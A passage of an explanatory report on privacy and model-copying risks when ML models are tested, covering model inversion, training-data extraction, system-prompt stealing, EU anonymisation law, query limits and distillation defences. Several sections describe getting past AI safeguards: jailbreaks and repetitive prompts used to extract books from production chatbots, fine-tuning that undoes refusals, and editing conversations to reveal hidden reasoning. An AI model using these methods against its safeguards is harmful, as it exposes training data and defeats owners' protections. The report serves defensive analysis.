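| G/G | 36% | 45 mg | 0.20 | 0.07 | 12% |
| A/G | 34% | 35 mg | 0.73 | 0.25 | 40% |
| A/A | 30% | 25 mg | 0.98 | 0.29 | 48% |

Without the model, the attacker would guess G/G, the most common variant. With it, the attacker guesses A/A.

On the real data, the attack guessed the VKORC1 variant correctly up to 58% of the time, compared with 36% for always guessing the most common variant. A model that Fredrikson and colleagues trained to predict the variant did only about five percentage points better than the attack. For CYP2C9, the attack did no better than always guessing the most common variant, which was correct 75% of the time.

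### Did the warfarin model leak anything?

It's debatable whether this was a privacy leak. Any accurate model of warfarin dosing has to reflect that people with certain genetic variants need less of it. Somebody who knows this can guess a patient's genotype from the dose, even if that patient was never in the dataset.

Fredrikson and colleagues had some evidence that the model leaked information about its training data. Their attack on VKORC1 was three percentage points more accurate for patients in the training data than for 853 others, and it was also more accurate for training patients on average across 100 other splits of the data. But the attack would still gain about 19 of its 22 points over the base rate for someone whose data was not used for training.

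A patient whose genotype becomes known is harmed whether or not their record was in the training data, but leaving the record out would hardly have helped. The only remedy for the harm that would remain is to restrict who can use the model, which Fredrikson and colleagues suggest for cases where privacy and usefulness conflict. They also trained differentially private versions of the model. An ε of 1 or less removed the training patients' extra risk, but in simulated trials the noisier doses caused more strokes, bleeding and deaths.

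The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national privacy authorities, has since proposed a test for leaks. Its draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) suggest comparing what someone can infer about a person from two versions of the output, one produced with that person's record and one without it. If the inference works equally well from both, it comes from knowledge of the population. By this test, the three points are a leak and the other 19 are not. This seems the right division, although an attacker can't tell from an average gap of three points which guesses to trust.

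The X-ray classifier takes only an image, so it has no missing field for an attacker to fill in. If it also took the patient's age and smoking history as inputs, a hospital that knew the classifier's output for a particular patient could try the same method.

### Reconstructing a face

Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart extended inversion to images in *Model Inversion Attacks that Exploit Confidence Information and Basic Countermeasures* (2015). They attacked face-recognition models that return a probability for each person they were trained to recognise. The attack needs no photograph of the target. It repeatedly adjusts the pixels of an image to raise the probability for the target's name. The resulting pictures were blurry, but skilled crowd workers could use them to pick the right person from a line-up with up to 95% accuracy.

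This worked partly because each category was one person, so a typical member of the category looked like that person. The X-ray program's categories are diseases. An image that scores highly for pneumonia combines features from thousands of patients, so it would be a class reconstruction that doesn't depict any particular person.

Adjusting pixels directly also works badly on large networks. An X-ray of 224 by 224 pixels has 50,176 values to adjust, and many combinations that look like static can still get a high score. Newer attacks therefore search only among realistic images. The attacker first trains a generator, a network that turns a short list of numbers *z* into an image *G*(*z*), on public pictures of the same kind. The attack then looks for the *z* that minimises

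−log *p*(*G*(*z*)) + λ*R*(*z*),

where *p* is the target model's probability for the chosen category. The first term rewards images that the model assigns to that category. The second penalises unrealistic images, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. *The Secret Revealer* (2020) introduced this approach for deep networks. In *Re-thinking Model Inversion Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks* (2023), Nguyen, Chandrasegaran and colleagues reported success rates above 90% on a standard benchmark of celebrity faces.

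### How access changes the search

An attacker with the weights, such as a hospital that has extracted them from the container, can calculate directly how to change each number in *z* to lower the total.

If the model returns only probabilities, the attacker can estimate the direction by changing the numbers in *z* one at a time. If *z* has 100 numbers, each step takes 101 queries, including one for the starting point. A search of 1,000 steps would take 101,000 queries, and a budget of 1,000 queries would run out during the tenth step. Better search methods need fewer queries, but a small budget is still a serious obstacle.

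When the attacker sees only labels, small changes usually don't change the answer. *Label-Only Model Inversion Attacks via Boundary Repulsion* (Kahla and colleagues, 2022) addresses this by testing points at a fixed distance from the current *z*. If some of them fall outside the target category, the attack moves away from them. If none do, it increases the distance and tests again. The search gradually moves towards the middle of the category, where the model is usually most confident.

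### What counts as a successful reconstruction

The high success rates may be overstated because of how researchers measure them. Researchers usually train a second classifier on the same private photographs as the attacked model and count a reconstruction as successful if that classifier recognises the target. But both classifiers can identify an image as the target even if it doesn't look like that person. *Revisiting Model Inversion Evaluation* (2025) argues that the standard method counts many of these false positives as successes.

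Another problem is that the generator makes every result look realistic. If a hospital trained a generator on its own X-ray archive, even a random *z* would give a convincing chest with ribs, a heart and perhaps a pacemaker. None of that detail has to come from the vendor's training data. A fair test would compare the reconstruction with the target's real X-rays, then repeat the attack on a model trained without that patient. As with simulated membership attacks, only the vendor can run this test.

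### Evidence from medical images

*The Secret Revealer* also attacked a chest X-ray model, but the model's categories were diseases, so the result is weak evidence about whether an attacker could recover an individual patient's scan. Other warnings about reconstructed scans concern federated learning. Wu and colleagues note that a malicious central server can try to reconstruct data from the participants' training updates, but a federated test doesn't produce these updates.

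The risk is much higher for models that generate medical images. *Unconditional latent diffusion models memorize patient imaging data* (Dar et al., 2024) reports that image generators trained on CT, MRI and X-ray datasets produced many scans that were copies of real patients' scans. The generators copied more when trained for too long and less when trained on larger datasets. Hospitals often want such generators because synthetic scans seem safe to share, so the copying defeats their purpose.

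For a classifier like the vendor's, the public evidence does not show that a hospital could recover a recognisable training X-ray. A vendor should worry more if it trained on very few patients, or if a category contains only one or two people with a rare disease.

### Memorisation in language models

A language model can generate text from its training data, so an attacker doesn't need to search for an input that fits. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (Cooper, 2026) distinguishes memorisation from extraction, which people often use interchangeably. Memorisation means that the model's weights store a piece of training data in some form, while extraction means that the model reproduces it, so a model can memorise text that nobody manages to extract.

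A short match is weak evidence that a model has memorized its training data, because any competent writer could produce a phrase like "two cups on the table". The usual minimum is 50 tokens, or about 37 words, reproduced exactly or almost exactly. The prompt also must not contain the text that the model is supposed to have memorized.

Researchers distinguish between discoverable and extractable text. Testing whether text is discoverable requires access to the training data, because the tester gives the model the first 50 tokens of a training passage and checks whether it produces the next 50. Text is extractable if an attacker without the training data can get the model to produce it. Testing for discoverable text gives the model's owner a better idea of how much the model has memorised, but extractable text is closer to what an outsider could steal.

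A hospital can fall between the two. It may know a patient's name and the standard opening of a discharge letter, but not the diagnosis another hospital wrote below it. If the vendor trained the model on that letter, the hospital might be able to extract the rest by prompting the model with the opening.

### Measuring the chance of extraction

Language models often choose each token at random from a list of likely ones, so the same prompt can give different answers. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, therefore measure the probability of getting an exact passage. It is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

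*P* = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*₅₀.

If every token has a probability of 90%, *P* is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. The attacker would expect to see the passage about once in 200 attempts. Cooper and colleagues count anything above 0.1% as extraction, which requires an average token probability of about 87%. Ordinary prose is rarely that predictable over 50 tokens unless the model has memorised it.

A test party that can see the probability of every token can calculate *P* in a single pass through the passage. If it sees only the generated text, it may need 1,000 attempts to find a passage with a *P* of 0.1%. Checking known passages for memorisation therefore takes much less computation with log-probabilities, although they don't reveal the text of unknown passages.

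Exact matching can also miss much of the extraction risk. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) describes a passage with no measurable chance of being reproduced exactly but an 86% chance of being reproduced with at most five edits. A medical record copied with so few changes could still expose the patient's history.

A model is more likely to memorise a text that is duplicated in its training data, because it adjusts its weights towards the text each time it trains on a copy. Ma, Domingo and colleagues (2025), in *Memorization*, found that popular books were easier to extract, probably because the training data contained more copies of them. Larger models are also more likely to memorise text. In the near-verbatim study, larger versions of Meta's Llama 2 generally had higher extraction risks.

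### From GPT-2 to whole books

In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2021), Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues first showed that the threat was practical. They generated large amounts of text with OpenAI's GPT-2, picked out the passages most likely to be memorised and checked them against the training data. They found hundreds of exact copies, including names, phone numbers and email addresses, and some of the copied text appeared in only one training document.

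In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues extracted over 10,000 memorised passages from ChatGPT with about $200 of queries. OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to behave as a chatbot, which made it less likely to recite its training data, but simple, repetitive prompts got around this.

More recent studies have looked at books, partly because of the copyright lawsuits against AI companies. Cooper and colleagues tested 200 books on 14 models with public weights. Most of the models had not memorised most of the books, but Llama 3.1 70B had memorised *1984* and the first Harry Potter book almost entirely. Given the first few words of the Harry Potter book, it produced a nearly perfect copy. Ma and colleagues used a Llama 3 model to rebuild *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* from the first 500 tokens.

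Commercial models have extra safeguards, such as training to refuse and filters on their outputs. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) tested four such models in August and September 2025, with access only to the text of their answers. The researchers gave each model the beginning of a book and repeatedly asked it to continue, using a jailbreak (a prompt designed to get around safeguards) where the model refused. The table gives the best results for the first Harry Potter book, counting only long passages that closely matched the original.

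| Model | Share of the book recovered | Jailbreak attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 258 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | None needed |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | None needed |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 5,179 |

GPT-4.1 stopped at the end of the first chapter. The settings differed between models, so the table isn't a ranking of their safety. Harry Potter is also an extreme case. Across the 11 copyrighted books that Ahmed and colleagues tried, most experiments recovered 10% or less. These models are old now, but the results show that a developer can't assume its safeguards will stop a determined tester.

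### A dispute over fine-tuning

Fine-tuning, or further training on a smaller set of examples, can make a model reproduce text it normally won't. In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three commercial-grade models to expand plot summaries into full passages. They reported that, when given summaries of books that were not in the fine-tuning data, the models reproduced up to 85–90% of some of these books.

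Cooper considers this headline figure invalid because the study counted any match of five or more words, collected matches from 100 answers per excerpt, and compared them with the whole book. The summaries could also have given away some of the wording. The study's own breakdown supports the objection to counting short matches. When the researchers fine-tuned the models on one author and tested them on others, matches covered an average of 48.5% of each book, but only 5.6% of that coverage, or less than 3% of an average book, came from passages of 50 words or more.

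Cooper accepts that the long passages are genuine extraction. For *Coraline*, passages of at least 50 words covered 68.9% of the book. Liu and colleagues also report two checks for chance matches using unrelated books. Without fine-tuning, GPT-4o averaged 7.4% coverage and never produced a match longer than 26 words. So fine-tuning seems to bring out memorised text, but the evidence doesn't support the claim that it recovers most of a typical book.

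A related experiment on Llama 3.1 405B is more worrying for a model owner. The original model readily reproduced books and the chatbot version hardly did, but fine-tuning the chatbot on novels by Haruki Murakami restored most of the copying. A test party that has a language model's weights can fine-tune it in the same way on its own computers, so the refusals that protect a hosted model are weak protection for one delivered in a container.

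### A coding model that outputs private source code

Suppose a vendor fine-tunes a coding model on a client's private software, and a tester gets the model to output one of the client's functions. The tester has recovered training data. This isn't reverse engineering, even though the output is source code, because the tester has learned nothing about the program that runs the model.

If a developer trains a coding model on its own internal software, the training data might include the model's inference code. A tester could then obtain part of that code through training-data extraction, without having the container. The developer could prevent this by leaving those files out of the training data.

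Memorisation is harder to prove for code than for prose, because much code is boilerplate that programmers write in nearly the same way everywhere. If a model gives each token of a standard 50-token file-opening routine a probability of 98%, the chance of it producing the routine exactly is 0.98⁵⁰, or 36%. That is far above the 0.1% threshold, even if the model has never seen the client's version.

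Better evidence comes from unusual details, such as internal project names, a programmer's comments or a harmless mistake found only in the client's code. The strongest test is to compare the model with one trained without the client's files. A tester without the original code can't be sure that the output was copied, because the model may have invented a plausible function. The client can compare the output with its code, but only if it learns of the output.

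### A system prompt drawn out by questions

Queries can also extract a system prompt, which is in the context (the text that the model reads before answering) rather than in the training data or the weights. Removing duplicates from the training data or training with differential privacy therefore does not protect it.

Zhao and colleagues divide these attacks into two kinds. In prompt stealing, the attacker asks questions designed to make the model repeat its instructions. In prompt reconstruction, the attacker studies the model's answers and writes instructions that produce similar ones. The reconstructed prompt may work as well as the original even if its wording differs. Zhao and colleagues cite studies in which attackers reconstructed complex prompts after limited interaction, and others in which commercial applications leaked prompts because their output filters were inconsistent.

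As with code, the model can make up a convincing answer. An attacker can ask in several ways, in separate conversations, and check whether the same text comes back. Matching answers are good evidence that the text is real, but not proof, since a model might repeatedly invent the same generic instructions about being helpful and polite.

A prompt is easier to protect than memorised text, because the owner can leave the commercial prompt out of the test or replace it with a plain one. However, the test then no longer measures the product that customers use. The owner can also change the prompt after the test, which makes any leaked copy out of date. The prompt should never contain passwords or customer records.

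The distinction disappears if the owner later trains the model on conversations that include the prompt, because the model could then memorise the prompt and reproduce it even when it is not in the context.

### When a model counts as personal data

If a model's weights contain information about identifiable patients, EU privacy law may treat the weights as personal data. A vendor that sends the X-ray container to a hospital would then be sending patients' health data, even though it sends no X-rays.

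The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) says that regulators must decide case by case whether a model trained on personal data is anonymous. A model built to reproduce that data, for example by imitating a particular person's voice, is never anonymous. Any other model is anonymous only if, for every person in the training data, it is very unlikely that somebody could extract their personal data directly from the model or that queries could produce it, even by accident. Regulators must consider all the means that the owner or anyone else is reasonably likely to use.

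The EDPB notes that limits on a model's outputs may reduce the risk from queries without protecting against someone who has direct access to the model. A vendor that hosts the X-ray model and returns only labels therefore has a better case for anonymity than one that ships the weights in a container. The opinion also allows regulators to expect less testing for an internal model than for a public one. A federated test falls between the two because its users are outside the company but known.

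The law has since moved towards what Chiara (2025) calls a "relative approach", under which the same data can be personal for one organisation and anonymous for another. The EU Court of Justice confirmed this approach in *EDPS v SRB* (2025). The EDPB's draft guidelines of July 2026 apply it to anonymisation in general and mention AI models specifically. According to Inside Privacy's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026), the public consultation ran until 30 October.

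Under the draft, a hospital that tests the model on the vendor's behalf has to use the vendor's perspective, so if the model is personal data for the vendor, it is personal data for the hospital too. A hospital that runs the test for its own purposes, for example before buying the program, is assessed on what it could find out itself. It could find out more than the vendor if the vendor trained on de-identified scans from that same hospital, because the hospital still has the names. The draft adds that data can also become personal for the sender if the recipient can identify people.

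The EDPB says that a ban on inversion in the test agreement can only supplement technical protection, and that regulators shouldn't treat a contractual ban like a legal prohibition. Even if the hospital has no motive to invert the model, the vendor may have to consider rogue employees and criminals who break into the hospital's network, depending on the circumstances.

The draft also requires anonymity to hold for everyone in the dataset. An attack that works on only one patient violates this requirement, provided the attacker can tell which result is reliable. Membership inference can count as such an attack. Whether the X-ray model meets the requirement may therefore depend on the one patient with a rare lung disease.

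If the model is personal data, the vendor needs a legal basis for sending it, and for health data also one of the narrow exceptions in Article 9 of the GDPR. If the hospital works on the vendor's instructions, the two also need a data-processing contract. Sending the container outside the European Economic Area is also subject to the rules on international transfers, which would affect a study like FeTS, with hospitals on six continents. A hospital that later puts the model into use should check whether the vendor trained it lawfully.

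To claim instead that the model is anonymous, the vendor needs supporting documents, including the results of simulated membership, inversion and extraction attacks. Under the 2024 opinion, passing these tests is evidence of resistance only to the attacks the vendor tried. The draft guidelines recommend repeating the assessment periodically, because attacks improve and more outside data becomes available. If a new attack succeeds, the vendor can withdraw a model from its own server but can't be sure of deleting a container from all 32 hospitals, so the agreement should at least require each hospital to delete it when the test ends.

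## Limiting the queries and outputs a test party gets

A vendor that keeps the X-ray model on its own server can limit how many images the hospital submits and how much of each answer the hospital receives. Both limits reduce the information about the model that leaves the server.

### Counting the bits

One bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question, so *n* bits can distinguish at most 2^*n* possibilities. A probability given to three decimals has 1,001 possible values, from 0.000 to 1.000, so it carries at most about 10 bits (log₂ 1,001). The 14 probabilities for one image therefore carry at most about 140 bits, while the model's 7 million 32-bit weights take up 224 million bits.

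| What the hospital gets for 1,000 images | Most it can carry | Share of the weights |
|---|---|---|
| 14 summary scores, to three decimals | 140 bits | 0.00006% |
| Yes-or-no labels | 14,000 bits | 0.006% |
| Probabilities to three decimals | 140,000 bits | 0.06% |
| 32-bit probabilities | 448,000 bits | 0.2% |
| Last hidden layer, 32-bit | 33 million bits | 15% |

Even with 32-bit probabilities, the hospital would need 500 such tests, or 500,000 images, to receive as many bits as the weights hold. Better mathematics can't overcome this limit, because the hospital can't distinguish between two models that give the same answers to every query.

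The real amount is usually lower. If only 5% of the labels are "yes", each label carries about 0.29 bits on average, and all 14,000 together carry about 4,000 bits. An attacker who creates images close to the model's cut-offs can get closer to one bit per label.

### Why a few bits can be enough

This comparison assumes the hospital knows nothing about the weights beforehand. Suppose the vendor took a public DenseNet-121, left its layers unchanged and trained only a new last layer. The hospital can run the same public layers on its own computer, so the only unknowns are the last layer's 14,350 weights and constants, which hold 459,200 bits. The agreed test returns up to 448,000 bits. With 25 more images, the hospital could solve for the whole layer, as it could when the vendor hid only that layer in an enclave.

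A useful copy also doesn't need the exact weights. Jagielski and colleagues made an 88% accurate copy of a classifier that recognises ten kinds of object. The original model's answers gave them at most 80,000 bits of information, and much of the rest came from unlabelled pictures. A hospital could use its X-ray archive in the same way.

Private facts about patients can take very few bits to encode. It takes one bit to record whether a patient was in the training data, and at most 1.6 bits to record which of three gene variants the patient has. A ten-digit phone number takes about 33 bits. An uncompressed X-ray of 224 by 224 pixels with 256 shades of grey takes 401,408 bits, far more than the labels could carry. But an attacker who searches among realistic images from a generator might need to find only 100 numbers of 32 bits each, or 3,200 bits in total.

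The count shows that an ordinary test can't leak an exact copy of a network the vendor trained from scratch. For the other attacks, the vendor has to look at what each restriction does.

### Releasing only metrics or labels

The strictest option is to give the hospital only the 14 summary scores. The hospital then has almost nothing to train a copy of the model on, and no results for individual patients.

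Reporting only an overall score protects the model's individual outputs only if the hospital can't choose a new set of images for each run. Suppose the model is right about pneumonia on 900 of 1,000 images. The hospital removes one image and runs the test again. If the score is now 899 out of 999, the model was right about the missing image. Repeating this for each image recovers the model's label for every image. The vendor should therefore allow one run on one fixed set, or at least refuse sets that overlap heavily.

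The scores also have to come from a computer that the hospital doesn't control, unlike in MedPerf's original workflow. If the vendor's server calculates them, the hospital has to send the vendor its diagnoses as well as its images.

Labels give the hospital more information. With only labels, copying a logistic model took about 2,050 queries instead of 41. Membership inference also works with only labels, as Choquette-Choo and colleagues showed with their noise attack. On data other than images, their attacks with 10,000 queries came within four percentage points of attacks that used the full probabilities, because the amount an input must change to flip its label is a good substitute for the model's confidence.

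Returning only labels protects the model much better when the vendor also limits queries. The noise attack needs about 2,500 queries per image, so a budget of 1,000 would run out before the attack finished a single patient. The hospital could then only make the weaker guess based on whether each label is correct.

### Fewer probabilities, or less exact ones

The vendor could return only the three highest of the 14 probabilities. With three decimals each, that cuts the maximum information returned per image from 140 bits to about 38. It does little against membership inference, which can work with just the probability of the correct diagnosis, because a good model usually ranks that diagnosis near the top. OpenAI's interface already returned only the top five log-probabilities when Carlini and colleagues recovered the last layers of two of its models. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation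 Defense?* (Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026) reports that many providers have since restricted log-probabilities because of this risk.

Rounding has a clearer effect. In the membership example, shadow models trained on the unusual X-ray had an average logit of 4, the others had an average of 2, and the target model's logit was 5. After rounding, the hospital knows only the range the target model's probability fell in, so it compares how often each group of shadow models gives a probability in that range.

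| What the server returns | Answer for this image | Likelihood ratio for membership |
|---|---|---|
| Unrounded probability | 0.9933 | 55 |
| Three decimals | 0.993 | 50 |
| Two decimals | 0.99 | 24 |
| One decimal | 1.0 | 5 |
| Label | Yes | 1.02 |

Reporting outputs to three decimals gives hardly any protection here, while reporting them to one decimal removes most of the evidence. But the hospital may be able to submit altered versions of the same image and combine the results.

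Rounding to one decimal also makes the three-query attack on the small logistic model less accurate. The attacker would calculate weights of 1.79 and −0.81 and a bias of 0.41, instead of the true values of 2, −1 and 0.5. The attacker can improve this crude copy with more queries.

Repeated queries can also weaken the protection that random noise gives. If the server adds fresh noise to every answer, an attacker who submits the same image 100 times and averages the answers reduces the noise to a tenth. The server can prevent this by storing its first answer and returning it for every repeat, but the attacker can then shift the image by one pixel so that the server treats it as new.

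More careful distortion, such as MemGuard's, doesn't stop the noise attack either. *Membership Inference Attacks on Machine Learning* (2021), a survey, reports that MemGuard was also vulnerable to attacks based on simple measures of the model's output. The survey concludes that hiding or distorting confidence scores is easy but might not protect privacy well enough.

### Fixed test sets and query budgets

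Many attacks, including exact extraction and model inversion, depend on choosing each query based on earlier answers. The vendor can stop this by having the hospital register hashes of its 1,000 images beforehand. The server then rejects any image whose hash isn't on the list.

A dishonest hospital could still register unsuitable images, such as 1,000 noisy versions of one patient's X-ray. Someone independent, perhaps a member of the benchmark committee, should look at the images before the vendor accepts the list. Even an honest-looking set allows basic membership inference and some distillation, because both can use ordinary test images. Registering the images also doesn't protect a simple logistic risk score.

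Libon and colleagues distinguish the query budget from the data budget, which is the number of distinct inputs an attacker has. An attacker with more queries than inputs can repeat the most useful inputs. A hospital with 1,000 approved images and 1,000 queries has none to spare. If a run crashes, the server can return stored answers for the finished images, so the vendor doesn't need to raise the limit. The vendor should also cap the total number of queries across all sites, because hospitals can pool their answers.

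A rate limit restricts how fast a test party can send queries, but not how many it can send in total. At one image per second, the 2.5 million queries for a noise attack on 1,000 patients would take 29 days, and the 5.3 billion needed to extract the small digit classifier would take 168 years. A rate limit is therefore enough to stop the attacks that need the most queries, but it only delays those that need fewer.

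### Who counts the queries

The vendor can't enforce a query budget if the hospital has the container. The vendor could add a counter that stops the program after 1,000 images, but the hospital could copy the container before the first run and start again from the copy. The hospital could also remove the counter from the code, or take the weights out of memory and run them in another program. MedPerf's original design runs the model without network access, so the software couldn't report the count to the vendor.

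Enforcing a limit requires every query to pass through a system that the hospital can't copy, reset or bypass. This could be the vendor's server, the server of an organisation that both sides trust, or an enclave at the hospital. The system has to check who is asking, record each query before answering it, and keep its count of queries when it restarts. It also has to do any rounding before the answers reach software that the hospital controls.

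### Hiding a language model's reasoning

Owners of language models can also withhold the reasoning that leads to an answer. Jiang (2026) tested this in *DistillGuard* by distilling a 14-billion-weight model into a 7-billion-weight one, using 10,000 prompts. The smaller model solved 31.4% of a set of maths problems when it trained on answers without the reasoning, compared with 67.8% when it trained on full answers. Its coding score didn't fall, probably because a program contains its own solution steps. Jiang also tested cutting answers off at 512 tokens, which lowered the maths score only to 64.4%.

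Removing the steps also reduced the original model's measured maths accuracy from 78.4% to 12.6%, even though the model had reached its answers before the defence removed anything. The defence may also have deleted or damaged many final answers. If so, the student trained on bad answers, and the experiment overstates how much hiding reasoning protects the model.

Commercial developers usually return a summary of the reasoning instead of removing it. In *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) tested whether these summaries protect the model. They used a weak model to expand the summaries into full reasoning and trained a student model on the result. They then trained the student with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and training favours the successful attempts.

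One test compared a student trained on expanded summaries with a student trained on the full original reasoning. The student trained on summaries did worse at first, but about as well after reinforcement learning. Results were similar with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5 mini. The students had only 3 billion weights and the tests covered only maths, so the result might not hold for large models or other tasks. But a serious competitor would almost certainly use reinforcement learning, so a defence that works only without it would give little protection.

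Developers have also had trouble keeping a model's full reasoning secret. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026) describes how providers send the reasoning to users in encrypted form to avoid storing it, and how researchers found ways to recover it.

### What each restriction blocks

The table assumes that the test party can reach the model only through a system that enforces the restriction.

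| Restriction | Copying the model | Membership inference | Model inversion | Training-data extraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metrics only, one run on a fixed set | Blocks | Blocks for individual records | Blocks | Blocks |
| Labels only | Raises cost | Raises cost | Raises cost | Doesn't apply to generated text |
| Top few probabilities | Raises cost | Little effect | Raises cost | Little effect |
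| Rounding or noise | Raises cost | Raises cost | Raises cost | Little effect |
| Hidden reasoning | Raises cost of distillation | Little effect | Doesn't apply | Little effect |
| Fixed inputs, independently approved | Blocks exact copying of deep networks, but not distillation | Blocks noise attacks, but not basic ones | Blocks step-by-step searches | Blocks prompts designed for extraction |
| Total of 1,000 queries | Blocks exact copying of deep networks, but not of simple models | Blocks most noise attacks, but not basic ones | Blocks long searches | Raises cost |
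| Rate limit | Delays | Delays | Delays | Delays |

Most restrictions on outputs only increase the number of queries an attacker needs, so they are useful mainly when the total number of queries is fixed. For the X-ray test, the vendor could approve the 1,000 images in advance, answer each one once and round the outputs to one decimal place. This would block exact copying and inversion searches. The test party could still perform weak membership inference and would have a small amount of data for training a copy.

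### Answers altered to spoil a copy

Some defences change a language model's answers so that they remain useful to people but make poor training data. In Jiang's experiments, the simplest of these, paraphrasing, had almost no effect on a student model trained on the answers, even at full strength. Replacing 30% of answers with deliberately wrong ones lowered the student's conversation score from 8.20 to 7.63 out of 10 but hardly affected its maths or coding. It also cut the original model's maths score by nearly a quarter, so honest users lost more than the copier did.

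Ma, Yeoh and colleagues (2026) got a better result in *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* by instructing a language model to rewrite the reasoning specifically to hinder distillation. They report a strong effect on student models with no loss in the original model's performance. Jiang's paraphraser was not designed to hinder distillation, which may explain the difference.

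The best-studied method is antidistillation sampling. As the model writes, it favours tokens that should make a student worse, based on calculations with a stand-in student. In the original tests, it cut the student's accuracy by about 40% at the cost of a 20% drop in the original model's accuracy. Libon and colleagues repeated the experiment with 5,231 school maths problems and a slightly more determined attacker:

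1. The attacker deleted repetitive passages from the answers, which needed no further queries. This alone recovered much of the lost accuracy.
2. With twice as many queries, the attacker could ask again when an answer was wrong. At the three mildest settings, the student then did almost as well as if there had been no defence.
3. If the attacker could also make every answer begin with the word "First", the student recovered almost completely at all the settings in the main test, given enough queries.

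In tests by Javaheri and colleagues, reinforcement learning also let student models trained on mildly spoiled answers catch up with those trained on normal ones. Only the heaviest spoiling still worked, and it cut the original model's performance by 86%. *The Distillation Game* (2026) likewise found that defences leak much more to students that concentrate on the most useful answers.

A newer idea is to alter answers only for suspicious users. *Antidistillation is Cheap* (2026) proposes changing the style of the model's reasoning when a detector flags a query, while keeping the answer correct. In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI advised US developers to subtly alter responses to suspected distillers. But they noted that the Chinese companies try to detect such countermeasures by checking the quality of the data they collect.

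These methods are risky in a test. A benchmark run can look like distillation, since both involve thousands of systematic questions from one account. If the server secretly alters its answers, the evaluator may publish a wrong score. The owner should exempt registered test accounts and say so in the agreement. Few changes to the X-ray model's output would be harmless, because the 14 probabilities are what the hospital is testing.

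### Spotting an attack in progress

Owners can rarely tell from a single query why somebody sent it, since a researcher and a competitor might both ask for the steps of a proof. They look instead for patterns across many queries and accounts. The NSA, CISA and FBI recommend watching for subscriptions with unusually heavy use, new accounts that immediately use their full allowance, and traffic on the scale of a large company. They also want developers and cloud providers to share information, because the campaigns they describe spread queries over several providers and switch routes automatically when one is blocked.

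Javaheri and colleagues think that existing defences that compare queries mostly detect attacks after they have happened, and that real-time versions are an important subject for research. Anthropic, however, caught MiniMax's campaign while it was still running, before MiniMax released the model it was training, and matched the campaign's timing to the company's public plans.

Blocking one subject is easier than recognising a user who is distilling the model. Javaheri and colleagues cite a case in which a rival developer tried to use Claude Fable 5 to improve its own model's hacking abilities. The attempt reportedly failed because safeguards stopped Fable 5 from answering cybersecurity questions. An owner could similarly restrict a test account to the benchmark's subject, although this would be hard for a broad test.

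Federated testing makes extraction attempts easier to detect in some ways, because the vendor knows which hospitals should have access and roughly what they will submit. The vendor can give each hospital its own key and investigate if one sends more than 1,000 images, many near-copies of one image, or images that look like random noise, which a chest X-ray service has no reason to accept.

Identity checks don't stop an intruder who has stolen a hospital's key, although the query budget still applies. Monitoring can't detect an attack that uses only the agreed images. For example, a hospital that runs basic membership inference on its saved results sends the same queries as an honest one.

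### Anthropic's October 2026 figures

In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported early evidence that new methods had reduced the data harvested by distillers by around 90 to 99%. A Reuters story in Deccan Chronicle, *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), gives the measure as "the number of reasoning tokens extracted by distillers", which Anthropic said was 10 to 100 times lower than before, an equivalent range.

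Anthropic can only count tokens that it traces to distillers, so the figure would overstate the improvement if some distillers moved to accounts it hadn't identified. The figure also measures only the quantity of reasoning taken. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* calls quantity a crude measure of impact, because another model's outputs are difficult to use well and can even make a student model worse. The results on summaries also suggest that competitors may not need the full reasoning. Still, a fall of at least 90% is a large improvement if it is roughly right, and it would make copying slower and more expensive.

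One of the new defences restricts how developers can edit conversations with Claude. During a conversation, the interface sends the user's software encrypted records of Claude's reasoning, which the software returns with the next message. Distillers had found that they could get Claude to reveal this reasoning by editing earlier parts of the conversation. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* explains that the interface now returns an error if the earlier messages, instructions or tools have changed. Developers can choose to have the reasoning dropped instead, but Claude then continues without it and may use many more tokens.

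Legitimate software also edits conversations, for example to shorten a long history, add reminders or change the available tools. Anthropic has provided other ways to do these things, but some developers have to rewrite their programs. A developer who removes a password from the history must also remove all the reasoning that came after it. Some newer models can read reasoning only in the account that produced it or a linked one, so switching accounts mid-task can make the next response slower and more expensive. People who use Anthropic's own apps don't have to change anything.

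The check applies to every account on Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. On Fable 5.1 and several other models, it covers only accounts opened since 31 August 2026, because Anthropic saw the most abuse from new accounts. This spared existing customers some trouble, but it left distillers with older accounts unchecked on those models.

A test party that uses its own software to run long conversations faces the same problems as other developers. Before comparing scores, it should check whether the model's earlier reasoning was dropped, because that may lower the model's score for a reason unrelated to its ability.

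### Watermarks and fingerprints

If prevention fails, the owner may still be able to prove that another model is a copy by finding a watermark or fingerprint in it. A watermark is a pattern the owner adds to a model or its answers in the hope that copies will inherit it. A fingerprint is a peculiarity the model already has, such as an unusual set of mistakes.

Ma and colleagues also used their rewriting method to add watermarks to a model's reasoning. They could reliably detect the watermarks in student models trained on that reasoning, with essentially no false alarms. But Javaheri and colleagues note that patterns hidden in text often disappear when somebody rephrases it. Someone who expands or rewrites the answers before training a copy on them might therefore remove the watermark by accident.

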